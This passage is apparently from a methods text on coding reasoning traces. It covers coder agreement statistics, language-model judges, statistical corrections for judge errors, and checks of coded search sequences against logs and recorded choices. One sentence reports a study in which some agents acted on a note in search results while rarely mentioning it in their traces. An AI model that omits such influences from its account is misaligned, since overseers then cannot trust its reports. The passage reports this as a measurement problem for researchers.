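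The result supports asking coders narrow questions. Coders asked to label the whole hotel trace "satisficing", "maximising" or "mixed" would have to decide how much weight to give the comparison in S7 relative to everything else. It is better to have them record each comparison separately and let a program apply the rule.

In the study by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, six unpaid volunteers from the researchers' academic networks judged 20 traces, answering yes or no to whether the model's thinking changed. Only a clear switch of method counted as a change, so a corrected sum or a word like "wait" did not. The volunteers were to answer no when in doubt.

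On average, two volunteers agreed on 70 percent of the traces, with a mean kappa of 0.42. Agreement was this low even though they had clear instructions, eight worked examples and only two possible answers. One reason may be that some traces are ambiguous. In one test item, a model looking for two numbers, the first smaller than the second, concludes that they are equal. It then identifies the conflict and starts to "consider all combinations". GPT-4o labelled this a change in thinking, but a reader could also see it as the same attempt continuing after a mistake.

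GPT-4o agreed with the volunteers' majority vote on 90 percent of the traces, with a kappa of 0.79. A majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, which makes it easier to agree with than a single volunteer, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o was a better coder than the volunteers. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared GPT-4o with the volunteers one at a time, the mean kappa was 0.51, much closer to the 0.42 among the volunteers.

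### How much agreement is enough

On a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which is still widely used, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Krippendorff is stricter. He usually advises relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. Such limits can mislead in at least two ways.

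Kappa depends on how common the code is, even when the coders' accuracy stays the same. The volunteers' results imply that they answered yes to roughly half of the 20 traces, far more than we would expect in ordinary data. If each volunteer has the same chance of judging any trace correctly, that chance must be about 82 percent for them to agree 70 percent of the time. With the same accuracy, they would still agree on 70 percent of the traces if only 5 percent contained a change of strategy, but kappa would fall from 0.42 to about 0.11.

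The real fall in kappa would probably be smaller, because many ordinary traces are easy to code. In a separate check, human annotators found no changes of strategy among 100 responses without words like "wait". Still, a kappa from a balanced test set does not necessarily apply to data where the code is rare.

Cut-offs also fail to separate random mistakes from systematic ones. Imagine two pairs of coders who each apply the satisficing test to 200 traces.

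| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say pass | 47 | 70 |
| Only the first coder says pass | 23 | 0 |
| Only the second coder says pass | 23 | 50 |
| Both say fail | 107 | 80 |
| Share of passes | 35% and 35% | 35% and 60% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Pair 2 has the higher kappa, so a researcher who looked only at kappa would wrongly prefer it. Its coders give very different answers to the main question, probably because only one of them counts leanings as commitments. In pair 1, the coders' mistakes cancel out, so both find the same share of satisficers.

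Pair 1 would be a poor choice, though, for a study of whether satisficers make worse bookings, because random mistakes would mix the two groups and make any real difference look smaller. How much agreement is enough therefore depends on how the labels will be used. The best check is to repeat the main analysis with each coder's labels. If the conclusion changes, the agreement was too low for that purpose, whatever the value of kappa.

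### Agreeing on the wrong code

High agreement shows that coders apply the same rule in the same way, but the rule may be bad. If a model only copies out the list of six hotels, two coders who count every named hotel as considered will agree perfectly, but wrongly, that it considered all six.

Dividing text into units consistently does not guarantee that the units are meaningful. Krippendorff points out that 30-second intervals are easy to separate and seem objective, but they can cut a question off from its answer. A program that divided traces every 20 words would produce the same boundaries each time, but many of the units would make no sense.

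Coders can also share a bias that the codebook doesn't cover, such as hindsight from having read the ending. Training can add another if one researcher trains all the coders, because they learn that person's way of reading hedges, and agreement rises whether or not the reading is right. Within each team that coded decisions in meetings, coders agreed reasonably well, but the teams disagreed with each other.

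d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro mixed in hidden items with known answers to check their volunteers' work. This catches careless coders. It can't catch a mistaken definition, because the same researchers wrote the definition and the answers. A better test is to give the raw traces and the research question, without the codebook, to someone outside the project and see whether that person finds the same options and commitments.

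A model's trace also may not show when its answer became fixed. Adding coders doesn't remove this limit, even if they all agree on S11, because they all read the same words.

### Whether to use a second coder

*Please explain your response* warns that coders make many free decisions, which is a good reason to have a second coder. A researcher working alone may hesitate over S5, remember which result the study predicts, and choose the code that fits it without noticing. A second coder who doesn't know the prediction will sometimes choose differently, and the disagreement makes the decision visible. It also reveals rules the first coder has been following without writing them down.

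The main argument against measuring agreement is the time it takes. Coding all the transcripts in the Game of 24 study by hand would have taken one person months, and a second coder would have doubled the work. For some codes the benefit would be tiny, because two people are unlikely to disagree about whether the word "Cedar" occurs in a sentence, and a program can check that anyway. A good kappa may also make readers trust a codebook that nobody has compared with anything outside the text.

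Researchers can get most of the benefit by having the second coder work on a random tenth of the traces, which in that study would take about 82 hours. The sample has to be random because agreement on hand-picked traces doesn't apply to the rest. Researchers can also give the second coder sentences with hedges and report agreement on those separately. If even this takes too long, a single coder can recode some traces after a few weeks without looking at the old labels. That shows whether the coder is consistent, but it won't reveal a misunderstanding the coder had both times. Publishing the traces with their labels would at least let other people look for it.

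## Using a language model as the coder

A team that hand-codes a tenth of its traces can give the codebook to a language model, the *model judge*, to code the rest. The hand-coded traces then serve as *reference labels* for measuring how often the judge is wrong. Wurgaft and colleagues had a model reconstruct each person's whole search this way, while Cheng and colleagues had one pick out only certain sentences.

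### Turning transcripts into search graphs

In the Game of 24 study, participants made 6,400 attempts at problems. Software reminded them to speak if they had been too quiet, but Wurgaft and colleagues still dropped 1,240 attempts whose recordings contained nothing relevant. Some of these were hard to spot because the speech-recognition model tends to transcribe silence as a stock phrase such as "Thank you." A program removed the known phrases, and a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the other transcripts by whether they had anything to do with the game. Some smaller exclusions then left 4,947 attempts.

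A second language model coded each of these transcripts by writing a short Python program that built the graph. Each node is the set of numbers still available, and each link is an operation. If a participant starts with 2, 4, 6 and 8 and adds the 2 and the 4, the link leads to a node with 6, 6 and 8. A subgoal such as "Can I make 12?" becomes a link that runs backwards from 24. The prompt contained the instructions, ten transcripts the researchers had coded themselves, the starting numbers, the response time and any answer the participant had submitted.

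Another program ran the code and checked for code that did not run, operations that led to the wrong numbers, and operations that used a number that was not available. The model then received the code back to correct, up to five times, and the researchers kept the version with the fewest problems.

Having the model write code makes many of its mistakes visible without a human reader. But a graph can obey the rules of the game and still misrepresent what the person said. If a player adds 6 and 8 but the model records 6 × 8 = 48, the checker won't flag an error.

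The hotel trace could be coded in the same way. For S7, the model might write:

```
visit("Dogwood", price=118, rating=8.4,
      compared_with="Cedar", sentence=7)
```

A program could check that the menu lists a Dogwood and that both figures appear in S7. It should take the figures from that sentence, not the menu, because a reasoner may misread a price. Correcting the price would erase a mistake that might explain the choice.

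To test the coding, two of the researchers coded 50 randomly chosen attempts by hand. They used the same prompt and checker as the models, and could also look at drawings of their graphs. Wurgaft and colleagues then used graph edit distance to compare the graphs from seven language models with the human ones. Every model agreed with the two humans significantly less than the humans agreed with each other. For the three best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, the difference was small enough that the distributions overlapped substantially. The human standard was also demanding, because two people who had helped design the scheme would probably agree more than two newly trained coders.

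Hand coding took about ten minutes per attempt. The researchers used Claude to code the full set, at about one and a half cents per attempt. That price doesn't include the time they spent writing the scheme and examples, but they would have needed most of that time for human coders too.

The graphs could not record some remarks, such as "There has to be some multiplication here", which narrows the search without naming an operation on particular numbers. Similarly, if the only available code were a visit to a hotel, S6 of the hotel trace ("Let me look at the others too") would go unrecorded because it doesn't name a particular hotel.

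Missing remarks matter most when a finding depends on something being absent. Among participants who failed problems that can only be solved with division, 47 percent had graphs that showed no attempt at division. Wurgaft and colleagues think that not considering division was a main cause of failure. That is plausible, but the 47 percent may also include people who thought of division without mentioning it, or who mentioned it in a remark the model missed.

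The study also had a control group of 60 people who played without being asked to speak. They solved 53 percent of their problems, against 49 percent for people who thought aloud about the same problems (p = 0.067), so speaking may make people slightly worse at the game. Speaking did not noticeably change which problems were hard. Success rates on each problem correlated at 0.79 between the two conditions and at 0.83 between two random halves of the think-aloud group. This comparison tests whether speaking changes the reasoning, not whether the model coded the speech correctly.

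### Picking out answer proposals

Cheng and colleagues needed to find answer proposals in traces thousands of words long. An answer proposal is a sentence where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. Searching for the word "answer" would miss many proposals, and searching for the final answer would miss any answer the model later gave up, so they divided the work between a language model and a simple program.

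For mathematics problems, the judge first copies every answer proposed in the trace exactly as written, including rejected ones. The program then puts a numbered tag after every sentence that contains one of these answers. Finally, the judge reads the whole tagged trace and returns the numbers of the tags that follow an answer proposal. Multiple-choice questions don't need the first step, because the program can tag every sentence that contains a stand-alone option letter, ignoring "A" and "I" when they are ordinary words.

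In the hotel trace, the list of proposed answers would contain only the Cedar. The program would tag S4, S5, S10, S11 and S12, and the judge should select S11 and S12. If S12 had been "I'll book it", the program would not have tagged it, and the judge could not have selected it even if the decision was clear. A program for this task would need the list of aliases from the codebook, and even with that list it could not always resolve what "it" refers to.

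The researchers labelled proposals by hand in 30 traces on competition mathematics and 30 on multiple-choice science questions. *Precision* is the share of the judge's selections that the researchers had also labelled, and *recall* is the share of the human labels that the judge found. Cheng and colleagues report both rates and the number of human labels, which together determine the other counts in the table.

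| | Human labels | Judge's selections | In both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 332 | 287 | 262 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Multiple choice | 209 | 219 | 190 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

These figures may overstate how well the judge performs. All 60 traces came from Olmo 3 32B, and the researchers used the same traces to refine the prompts. They then ran the pipeline on traces from two other models and on three other benchmarks, where the wording of proposals may differ. A fair test would need new traces from every model, labelled after the prompts were final.

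The reported rates are too low in one respect, because they leave out the researchers' hand check of the ends of traces, which added final proposals that the judge had missed. The coding therefore probably misses fewer final proposals than earlier ones, which suits a study that compares the two but would distort a count of where proposals occur.

### What the judge's mistakes do to a count

Suppose a trace contains T true proposals and the judge selects M sentences. The number of correct selections is T × recall, and it is also M × precision. It follows that

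M / T = recall / precision.

This ratio is about 0.86 for mathematics (0.79 / 0.91) and about 1.05 for multiple choice (0.91 / 0.87). If a model made exactly ten proposals per trace on both kinds of question, the judge would count about 8.6 for mathematics and 10.5 for multiple choice. The multiple-choice count would be 21 percent higher even though the model's behavior was the same.

The error can also make a real difference look smaller. Olmo 3 32B averaged 10.4 counted proposals on the AIME problems and 8.3 on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions. Dividing by the two ratios gives about 12.0 and 7.9, which widens the gap from about two proposals to about four. This correction is rough because it assumes that the error rates from 30 traces hold for the rest, and it ignores the final proposals that the researchers added by hand.

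The ratio can be near 1 even when some labels are wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the judge missed 19 proposals and selected 29 sentences that were not proposals, and these errors nearly cancel in the total. They don't cancel when the researcher needs to identify the first proposal. If the misses in mathematics are spread evenly, the judge overlooks the first proposal in about one trace in five and places the commitment point at a later sentence.

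Misses can also lower the count of distinct answers. A rival answer that a model proposes six times will almost certainly be counted, but one proposed only once has about a one in five chance of being missed. The finding that most traces contain a single distinct answer may therefore be somewhat overstated for mathematics. Wrong selections raise the count if the judge mistakes an intermediate result for a rival answer.

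### Testing the judge for typical mistakes

An overall accuracy figure does not show why a judge goes wrong. Four kinds of mistake are common enough to deserve their own tests.

A judge may solve the task when it should be reading the trace. Given the hotel menu and the requirements, a capable model can work out which hotel is best, and may then record that hotel as considered or chosen. Cheng and colleagues include the sentence "Do not solve the problem yourself" in the first prompt for mathematics. The judge may ignore this instruction, so the researcher should test it by editing some traces so that the reasoner makes a poor choice. If S12 is changed to "I'll book the Birch", the judge should report a booking of the Birch, even though the Birch breaks the price limit. The researcher can also compare the judge's accuracy on traces with right and wrong answers. A judge that does much worse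 on the wrong ones is probably relying on its own solution.

Some judges invent options or merge two into one. To catch inventions, the codebook can require a sentence number and an exact quotation for every label, and a program can check that the quotation occurs in that sentence and contains the option's name or an alias. Merging is harder to detect because each quotation may be genuine, but it can be tested with traces that contain easily confused options, such as a "Cedar Inn" and a "Cedar Lodge" at different prices. A judge can also split one option into several when it is written in different forms. The judge in the mathematics pipeline lists "1/2" and the same fraction in typeset notation separately, which is useful for finding sentences, but a program has to recombine the forms before distinct answers are counted.

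Hindsight affects models as well as people. The final judge in Cheng and colleagues' pipeline reads the whole trace, and the coder in the Game of 24 study also received the participant's submitted answer. The answer may help the model interpret an unclear transcript, but it could also lead the model to add a step the person never mentioned. To test for hindsight, the researcher can keep S1 to S5 of the hotel trace and write two endings, one that books the Cedar and one that books the Dogwood. The label for S5 should be the same in both. If it isn't, the judge should receive only the text up to the sentence it is coding. That takes 12 requests for the hotel trace and several hundred for a long one, so a team may want to do this only for sentences that could be commitments.

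A judge may miss items in long traces. Felder and colleagues mention a small reasoning model that wrote more than 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on an average mathematics question. The researcher can insert sentences such as "The Elm is €150" at known places and measure what share the judge finds near the beginning, in the middle and near the end. If it finds fewer in the middle, shorter overlapping passages may help. Cheng and colleagues ask the judge to list only the tags that qualify, so a rejected tag looks the same as an overlooked one. Asking for a yes or no on every tag would show which ones the judge overlooked.

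These tests use edited or invented text, which can be easier or harder to code than real traces. They are good for finding a fault and checking whether a new prompt fixes it, but the judge's error rates should come from real traces that nobody used to write the prompt.

### Can the model replace a coder?

A language model that agrees with the majority of human coders on 85 percent of sentences may be better or worse than a human coder, depending on how often individual humans agree with that majority. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the model with each human in turn. Their test needs at least three human coders and roughly 50 to 100 items.

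The procedure leaves out one coder and compares how well the model and that coder agree with the remaining coders on each item. Suppose the model does better than the omitted coder on 6 of 100 sentences, worse on 10, and equally well on 84. The model is then at least as good on 90 percent of the sentences and the coder on 94 percent, so the coder is ahead by 4 percentage points. Because the model is much cheaper, the test allows it to fall short by a margin ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled coders and 0.2 for experts.

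The model "wins" against this coder if its shortfall is significantly smaller than the margin ε. In the example, the shortfall and its standard error are both 0.04. With ε at 0.15, the test statistic is (0.04 − 0.15) / 0.04 = −2.75, so the model wins. With ε at 0.1, it is −1.5, which is not significant. The procedure repeats this test for every coder, adjusts for the number of tests, and accepts the model if it wins against at least half of them. A model can therefore be accepted without being better than the humans. In the example, it was slightly worse than the coder but still won with ε at 0.15.

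The basic test is also unsuitable for rare codes. If all human coders mark the same three commitments in 100 sentences and a judge marks nothing, the judge ties with each coder on 97 sentences and loses on three. Its shortfall is 0.03, so it beats every coder even with ε at 0.1. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels. Another solution is to test the judge on whole traces, with the commitment point as the label.

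*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, avoids this problem by using Krippendorff's alpha. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's label, and compares alpha before and after the replacement, repeating this on many random resamples of the items. By default, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than a tenth in at least 95 percent of the resamples. If the human alpha is 0.70, disagreement is 0.30, so alpha must stay above 0.67. In the example with three commitments, the silent judge would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.49 and fail.

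The newer test is also more practical because different people can label different items, as long as each item has at least three labels. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha among the human labellers is at least 0.2, because when people barely agree, there is little shared judgement for a model to preserve.

Results vary widely by task. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets. But on images of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on questions about colour and had trouble with those about shape. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt helped nearly every model, while asking for step-by-step reasoning often made the labels worse. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, which passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used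 its best prompt. A model that codes hotel names well may still code commitment badly, so each code in the codebook needs its own test.

Neither test would work with the reference labels described so far. The Game of 24 study had two human coders, and the six volunteers who looked for changes of strategy in mathematical reasoning judged only 20 traces. A team that wants to run either test has to plan for a third coder from the start.

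### When the choice of model changes the finding

Even an accurate model can lead to a wrong conclusion if its mistakes are related to what the study compares. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies with 18 language models and several prompts, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They checked whether each result matched the one from human labels.

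Baumann and colleagues found that about 31 percent of conclusions were wrong with the best models and half with the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The error rate approached 70 percent when the p-value was near the usual 0.05 threshold. Newer models probably label more accurately than those in the study, but the researchers found that even highly accurate models could produce wrong conclusions. Good agreement among human coders did not make wrong conclusions less likely.

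Prompt wording explained less than 1 percent of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could account for. Yet by choosing among the models and a few paraphrased prompts, they could produce a false positive for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect. Both results can hold because no wording was much safer than the others on average, but for any one hypothesis, some combination of model and wording usually gave the desired answer. A researcher who tries several combinations and keeps the one with the clearest result can therefore reach a false conclusion without intending to. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

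In the Game of 24 study, one finding depends on which model does the coding. In Claude's graphs, participants solved 65 percent of the problems where they set one subgoal and 53 percent where they set none. With DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick as coders, the patterns for subgoals were weaker or not significant. Wurgaft and colleagues note that these two models made many more errors, which could have hidden a real effect. But Claude had access to the participant's submitted answer, so it may also have been more likely to code a subgoal in a successful attempt. The hand-coded sample of 50 random attempts is too small to settle the question, because only 9 percent of all attempts contained a subgoal in Claude's graphs, which would be four or five in the sample.

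Scores are even harder to compare across judges than yes-or-no labels. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi had each reasoning model score the backtracking in its own traces, so changing the model changed both the traces and the judge. The cut-offs they chose for Qwen3-8B did not carry over to Qwen3.5-9B, which gave mostly very low or very high scores. For wrong AIME 2024 traces from Qwen3.5-9B, raising the cut-off from 10 to 30 increased the average number of bursts from 2 to about 10. A stricter cut-off can produce more bursts because it removes the weak backtracks that had joined several bursts into one.

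Wrong traces contained more bursts than correct ones in all 12 combinations of model and dataset at the cut-offs compared, so that finding seems fairly robust. The burst counts are not good evidence that one model backtracks more than another. To compare models, a single judge should code the traces of both, and human coders should check its coding of each model's traces.

### Correcting the result with a hand-coded sample

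Better prompts reduce a judge's mistakes but rarely eliminate them. Coding more traces doesn't help, because it only makes the wrong estimate more precise. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which labels that were 90 percent accurate produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. Hand-coding a random sample of traces can correct the estimate, because it shows how far off the judge's average is and in which direction.

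Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the simplest version. The corrected estimate is the judge's average over the large set of traces, minus the judge's average error in the hand-coded sample:

corrected share = judge's share in the large set − (judge's share − human share in the sample).

Suppose researchers have 2,200 hotel traces and want to know how many fit satisficing. Human coders label a random sample of 200, and the judge labels all 2,200. The judge labels 48 percent of the other 2,000 traces as fitting. In the hand-coded sample, the two sets of labels compare as follows.

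| | Human: fits | Human: does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: fits | 64 | 26 |
| Judge: does not fit | 6 | 104 |

The judge is right on 168 of the 200 traces, or 84 percent. But it labels 90 as satisficers where the humans label 70, so it overestimates their share by 10 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 48 − 10 = 38 percent.

The margin of error has two parts, one for the judge's average error and one for its share in the large set. In the sample, the error is +1 for 26 traces, −1 for 6 and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.15. The judge's labels in the large set have a variance of 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.25. The 95 percent margin is therefore

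1.96 × √(0.15 / 200 + 0.25 / 2,000) ≈ 0.058.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels alone | 48% | ± 2.2 points |
| Hand-coded sample alone | 35% | ± 6.6 points |
| Corrected | 38% | ± 5.8 points |

The judge's labels alone give the narrowest margin, but their interval, from about 46 to 50 percent, lies entirely above the corrected one, which is more trustworthy. The judge still adds less information than 2,000 extra labels might suggest. Without it, the team would have to hand-code about 260 traces to reach a margin of 5.8 points, about 60 more than it did.

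With a poor judge, the corrected margin can be wider than the margin from the hand-coded sample alone. *PPI++* (2023), a later version of *Prediction-powered inference*, solves this by weighting the judge's labels. A weight of 0 leaves the judge's labels out, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 36.8 percent with a margin of 5.0 points. Without the judge, the same precision would require about 350 hand-coded traces.

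A single correction can bias a comparison between groups, because the judge may make different mistakes in each. If it overcounts satisficers by 10 points on short menus and by 2 on long ones, subtracting the average error from both would leave a false difference of 8 points. The researcher could hand-code a sample from each group and correct each group's estimate separately. Egami and colleagues propose *design-based supervised learning*, which handles many such comparisons at once by correcting the label of each trace before the analysis.

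In its simplest form, a trace that nobody has hand-coded keeps the judge's label, 1 or 0. A hand-coded trace receives

judge's label + (human label − judge's label) / π,

where π is the probability that this trace was chosen for hand coding. If π is 0.1, the judge says 1 and the human says 0, the corrected label is 1 − 10 = −9. That number makes no sense for a single trace, but it works in an average, since one error in a random tenth of the traces stands for about ten errors in the whole set. The researcher can then use the corrected labels as the outcome in an ordinary regression, for example to see whether longer menus produce more satisficers. The full method also uses the hand-coded traces to improve the judge's labels before it applies this correction.

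The probability π must be known and above zero for every trace, but it can vary between traces, which helps with rare codes. In the Game of 24, human coders could take half of the 445 attempts with a subgoal in Claude's graphs and 5 percent of the others. At ten minutes each, these roughly 450 attempts would take about 75 hours. The sample would include over 200 attempts where Claude had found a subgoal, and the rest could be used to estimate how often it had missed one. Choosing interesting transcripts by eye would not work, because nobody could calculate π.

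Correction reduces false findings but misses more real ones. Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of combining human and model labels. Methods such as design-based supervised learning brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. When false positives were the main concern, 100 human labels alone often did better than 100,000 model labels. Adding traces for the judge to code can't make up for a small human sample. In the satisficing example, even an unlimited number of judge-coded traces would reduce the margin of the plain correction only from 5.8 points to 5.4, while hand-coding another 200 traces would reduce it to about 4.4.

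## Checking extracted search sequences against behaviour

Testing an extracted search sequence takes evidence from outside the text. A hand-coded sample can only move a model judge's results towards the human labels, so if the human coders are wrong about the search, the corrected estimate is wrong too. Two coders who read the hotel trace will probably both record Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Cedar. If the person also looked at the Fir but never mentioned it, both coders will miss it and still agree perfectly.

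The checks, from weakest to strongest, compare the codes with the final choice, a log of actions, choices recorded during the search, choices on new menus, and what happens when the researcher rearranges the menu.

### The final choice

The option coded as the commitment should match the one the reasoner took. In the hotel trace, it matches under all four rules for the commitment point, because S5, S11 and S12 all concern the Cedar. The check therefore can't show whether the reasoner settled before or after looking at the Dogwood, and a coder who had read only S12 would pass it. Almost any rule would have matched the final answer in the traces that Cheng and colleagues studied, since most of those traces contained only one proposed answer.

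A good outcome is also weak evidence of why a search ended. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents that knew their step limit tended to search until they reached it. With several models, these agents still succeeded at least as often as agents that had to follow a stopping rule based on the evidence.

A mismatch is more useful. If the codes end with the Cedar but the site booked the Birch, the coder may have misread S12, the reasoner may have reconsidered after the text ended, or an agent may have clicked the wrong button. Such cases should be rare enough to read one by one.

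### A log of actions

A booking site can record which hotel pages a person opens, and an agent's software can record which tools the agent calls. Suppose the log for the hotel trace shows that the reasoner opened the Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Fir, in that order. Precision and recall, used above to test a model judge, can also measure how well the coded hotels match this log.

| Rule | Coded as considered | Also in the log | Precision | Recall |
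|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm | 4 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Examining | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | 4 | 4/4 | 4/5 |

The examining rule does better because it leaves out the Elm, which the reasoner named but never opened. Neither rule can recover the Fir, since no sentence mentions it.

The scores are less impressive than they look, because any two lists of five hotels from a menu of six share at least four, so the naming rule could not have scored below 4/5. Four hotels picked at random from the menu would all be among the five opened a third of the time. With such a short menu, the order in which people opened the pages is more informative than the list, provided the site shuffles the menu for each person. Without shuffling, most people may go down the page in order, and a coder could guess the sequence without reading the trace.

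The missing Fir matters most for claims about stopping. In a shorter trace where the reasoner books the Cedar straight after S4, the coded sequence would be Alder, Birch, Cedar, and the reasoner would look like a satisficer. If the log shows that they opened the Fir after the Cedar but before booking, the Cedar was not the last new hotel they searched, and the trace fails the test. If they opened the Fir before the Cedar, the result depends on whether the Fir met the standard in S1. At €100 with a rating of 8.5, it would have, and a satisficer would have stopped there. If they opened the Fir only after booking, the claim is unaffected.

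In the full trace, the Dogwood already causes a fail when the cut is at S11. The Fir brings the reasoner closer to maximising, because only the Elm is missing. If the list of results showed that the Elm cost more than €120, the reasoner didn't need to open its page and may have compared every acceptable hotel.

Leaving out later options mostly raises the count of satisficers. If the extracted sequence omits a hotel that the reasoner opened after the chosen one, a trace that should fail can pass. The opposite error is rare because it requires the omitted hotel to complete the menu. Suppose 70 of 200 traces pass, but the logs show that in 20 of those 70 the reasoner opened another hotel after the chosen one and before booking. The share of satisficers then falls from 35 to 25 percent. To find such cases, the researcher needs a common clock for the log and the transcript, so that each opened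 page can be placed between two sentences.

How much a trace leaves out also depends on its source. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examined runs in which agents acted after a note appeared in a search result. Several models mentioned the note in at most 2 percent of these runs, while MiniMax M2 mentioned it in 72 percent. The same coder would have very different recall on these two kinds of trace.

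Logs are also an imperfect record of search, because an opened page may go unread and a reasoner can learn about an option without opening it. Dean's predictions about search data assume that the researcher observes exactly which alternatives a person looked at, and in what order. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models a keyword search and a tool for opening documents from small fictional collections. The search results included nine-word snippets that often revealed a document's main claim, so a model could use a document that the log listed as unopened.

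The recording method also affects how many returns to already-seen facts the log contains. In an experiment in Lausanne, students chose mobile phones from a table of facts. In one condition they uncovered each fact with a mouse, and in the other an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw about the same share of the facts in both conditions, 59 and 63 percent. But with the mouse, 27 percent of their looks went back to a fact they had already seen, compared with 57 percent with the eye tracker. A search sequence includes these returns, so the same coding could match one log well and the other badly.

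Where a log exists, it should supply the data it records best. *CAVEAT* used the action log to identify the products each shopping agent visited and the result page where it stopped. It hand-coded only what the log could not contain, such as the agent's stated reason for stopping and whether the agent had added a priority the user never mentioned. For the hotel choice, the log would supply the sequence, and the text would supply the evaluations and the commitment point. The sequence is still worth coding from the text for a sample, because comparing the result with the log shows how far to trust coded sequences where no log exists.

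### Choices recorded during the search

A log of pages shows where the reasoner looked, but not which option they favoured at the time. Caplin and colleagues designed their experiment to record the current favourite. Each round began with a $0 option selected, above a list of 10, 20 or 40 options written out as sums with three or seven operations each. Students could change their selection whenever they liked. Their payment depended on the option selected at a random moment in the two-minute round, which was more likely to fall early and was revealed only afterwards. In a survey, 58 of the 76 students said directly that they had always kept their favourite selected.

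In *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, Caplin and Dean (2011) work out when such a record could come from sequential search, in which a person examines options one by one and keeps the best so far. If the options are sums of money, each newly selected option must be worth at least as much as the one before. To see how often chance would produce this pattern, Caplin and colleagues simulated people who switched at random. Of the 76 students, 68 followed the pattern more closely than 95 percent of the simulations with the same number of choices.

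The researchers then estimated the value above which these students stopped searching. The table also gives the share of all students' decisions to stop or continue that fit the estimate.

| Options | Three operations: stopping value | Decisions that fit | Seven operations: stopping value | Decisions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | 90% | $6.36 | 81% |
| 20 | $11.18 | 87% | $9.95 | 78% |
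| 40 | $15.54 | 82% | $10.84 | 78% |

Stopping at random would fit half of the decisions. The shares somewhat overstate the fit, because the researchers estimated the stopping values from the same rounds. But a rule based on time fits much worse. Students who found a valuable option right away stopped quickly, and those who switched most took longest, whereas people with a fixed time limit would all have stopped after about the same time.

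For the hotel choice, this kind of record would test the coder's label for the current favourite after each sentence. If the person selected the Cedar after S4 and kept it selected, the labels are right about the favourite, though perhaps one sentence late. If they switched to the Dogwood after S7 and back after S11, they had a preference that the words "slightly better but dearer" did not make clear, and the last stretch starts at S11 instead of S5.

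The clicks can't show when the person settled, because the payment rewards keeping the best option selected whether or not the search is over. Someone who plans to look at three more hotels has the same reason to select the Cedar as someone who has finished. Only the button that ends the round marks the end of the search.

If a person works strictly down the list, the researcher can assume that they examined every option above a selected one, including those they never selected. By the researchers' test, 53 percent of the students searched from top to bottom. Their selections fit this assumption in about 92 percent of cases with three-operation sums, but in only about 58 percent with seven-operation sums. Using screen position to infer which options people examined is therefore risky when options are hard to assess.

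Paying for a random moment also changes the incentive to search. If a student keeps looking after 90 seconds, the computer has probably already drawn its moment, and a better find will earn nothing. Let J(t) be the probability that search from time t onwards still affects the payment, and q the probability that one more period of looking reveals an option's value. In the notation used earlier for the buyer on the car lot, the stopping value r(t) satisfies

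∫ (u − r(t)) f(u) du = k / (q J(t)), integrated from r(t) to infinity.

As J(t) falls, the right-hand side rises and r(t) has to fall, so the student should accept less as the round goes on. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence of this decline within rounds, but some evidence that students settled for less overall than when only the final choice counted. Students also missed the best option more often. With ten seven-operation sums, 47 percent missed it, against 24 percent in the ordinary version. A record of provisional choices can therefore test the coding of a search, but recording them may shorten the search.

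### Predicting new choices

If the codes capture how a person chooses, they should predict what the person chooses from a menu the text never described. From S1, S10 and S11, a coder could predict that the reasoner will take the first refundable hotel under €120 with a rating of at least 8. A coder who missed S10 would sometimes predict a non-refundable hotel. The test needs menus on which such rules lead to different bookings, because nearly any rule can predict the choice of a hotel that is better than the rest in every way.

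The Lausanne experiments used interactive process tracing. In the first, students made 30 choices, each among four mobile phones. Each student then worked with an experimenter to turn their way of choosing into an exact procedure that a computer could follow, with cut-offs such as a maximum price. Students earned one Swiss franc for every choice their procedure reproduced. The procedures reproduced 73 percent of choices on average, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, 34 percent for procedures borrowed from other students, and 66 percent for the standard strategy that best fitted each student.

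In the second experiment the students could also decline all four phones, and their procedures reproduced 66 percent of choices. Part of the shortfall comes from the students' inconsistency, as they made the same choice only 73 percent of the time when the same four phones came up again. The procedures were right 78 percent of the time where the students were consistent and 40 percent where they were not. Any check by prediction needs to repeat some choices, since no coding can reliably predict choices that the person would not repeat.

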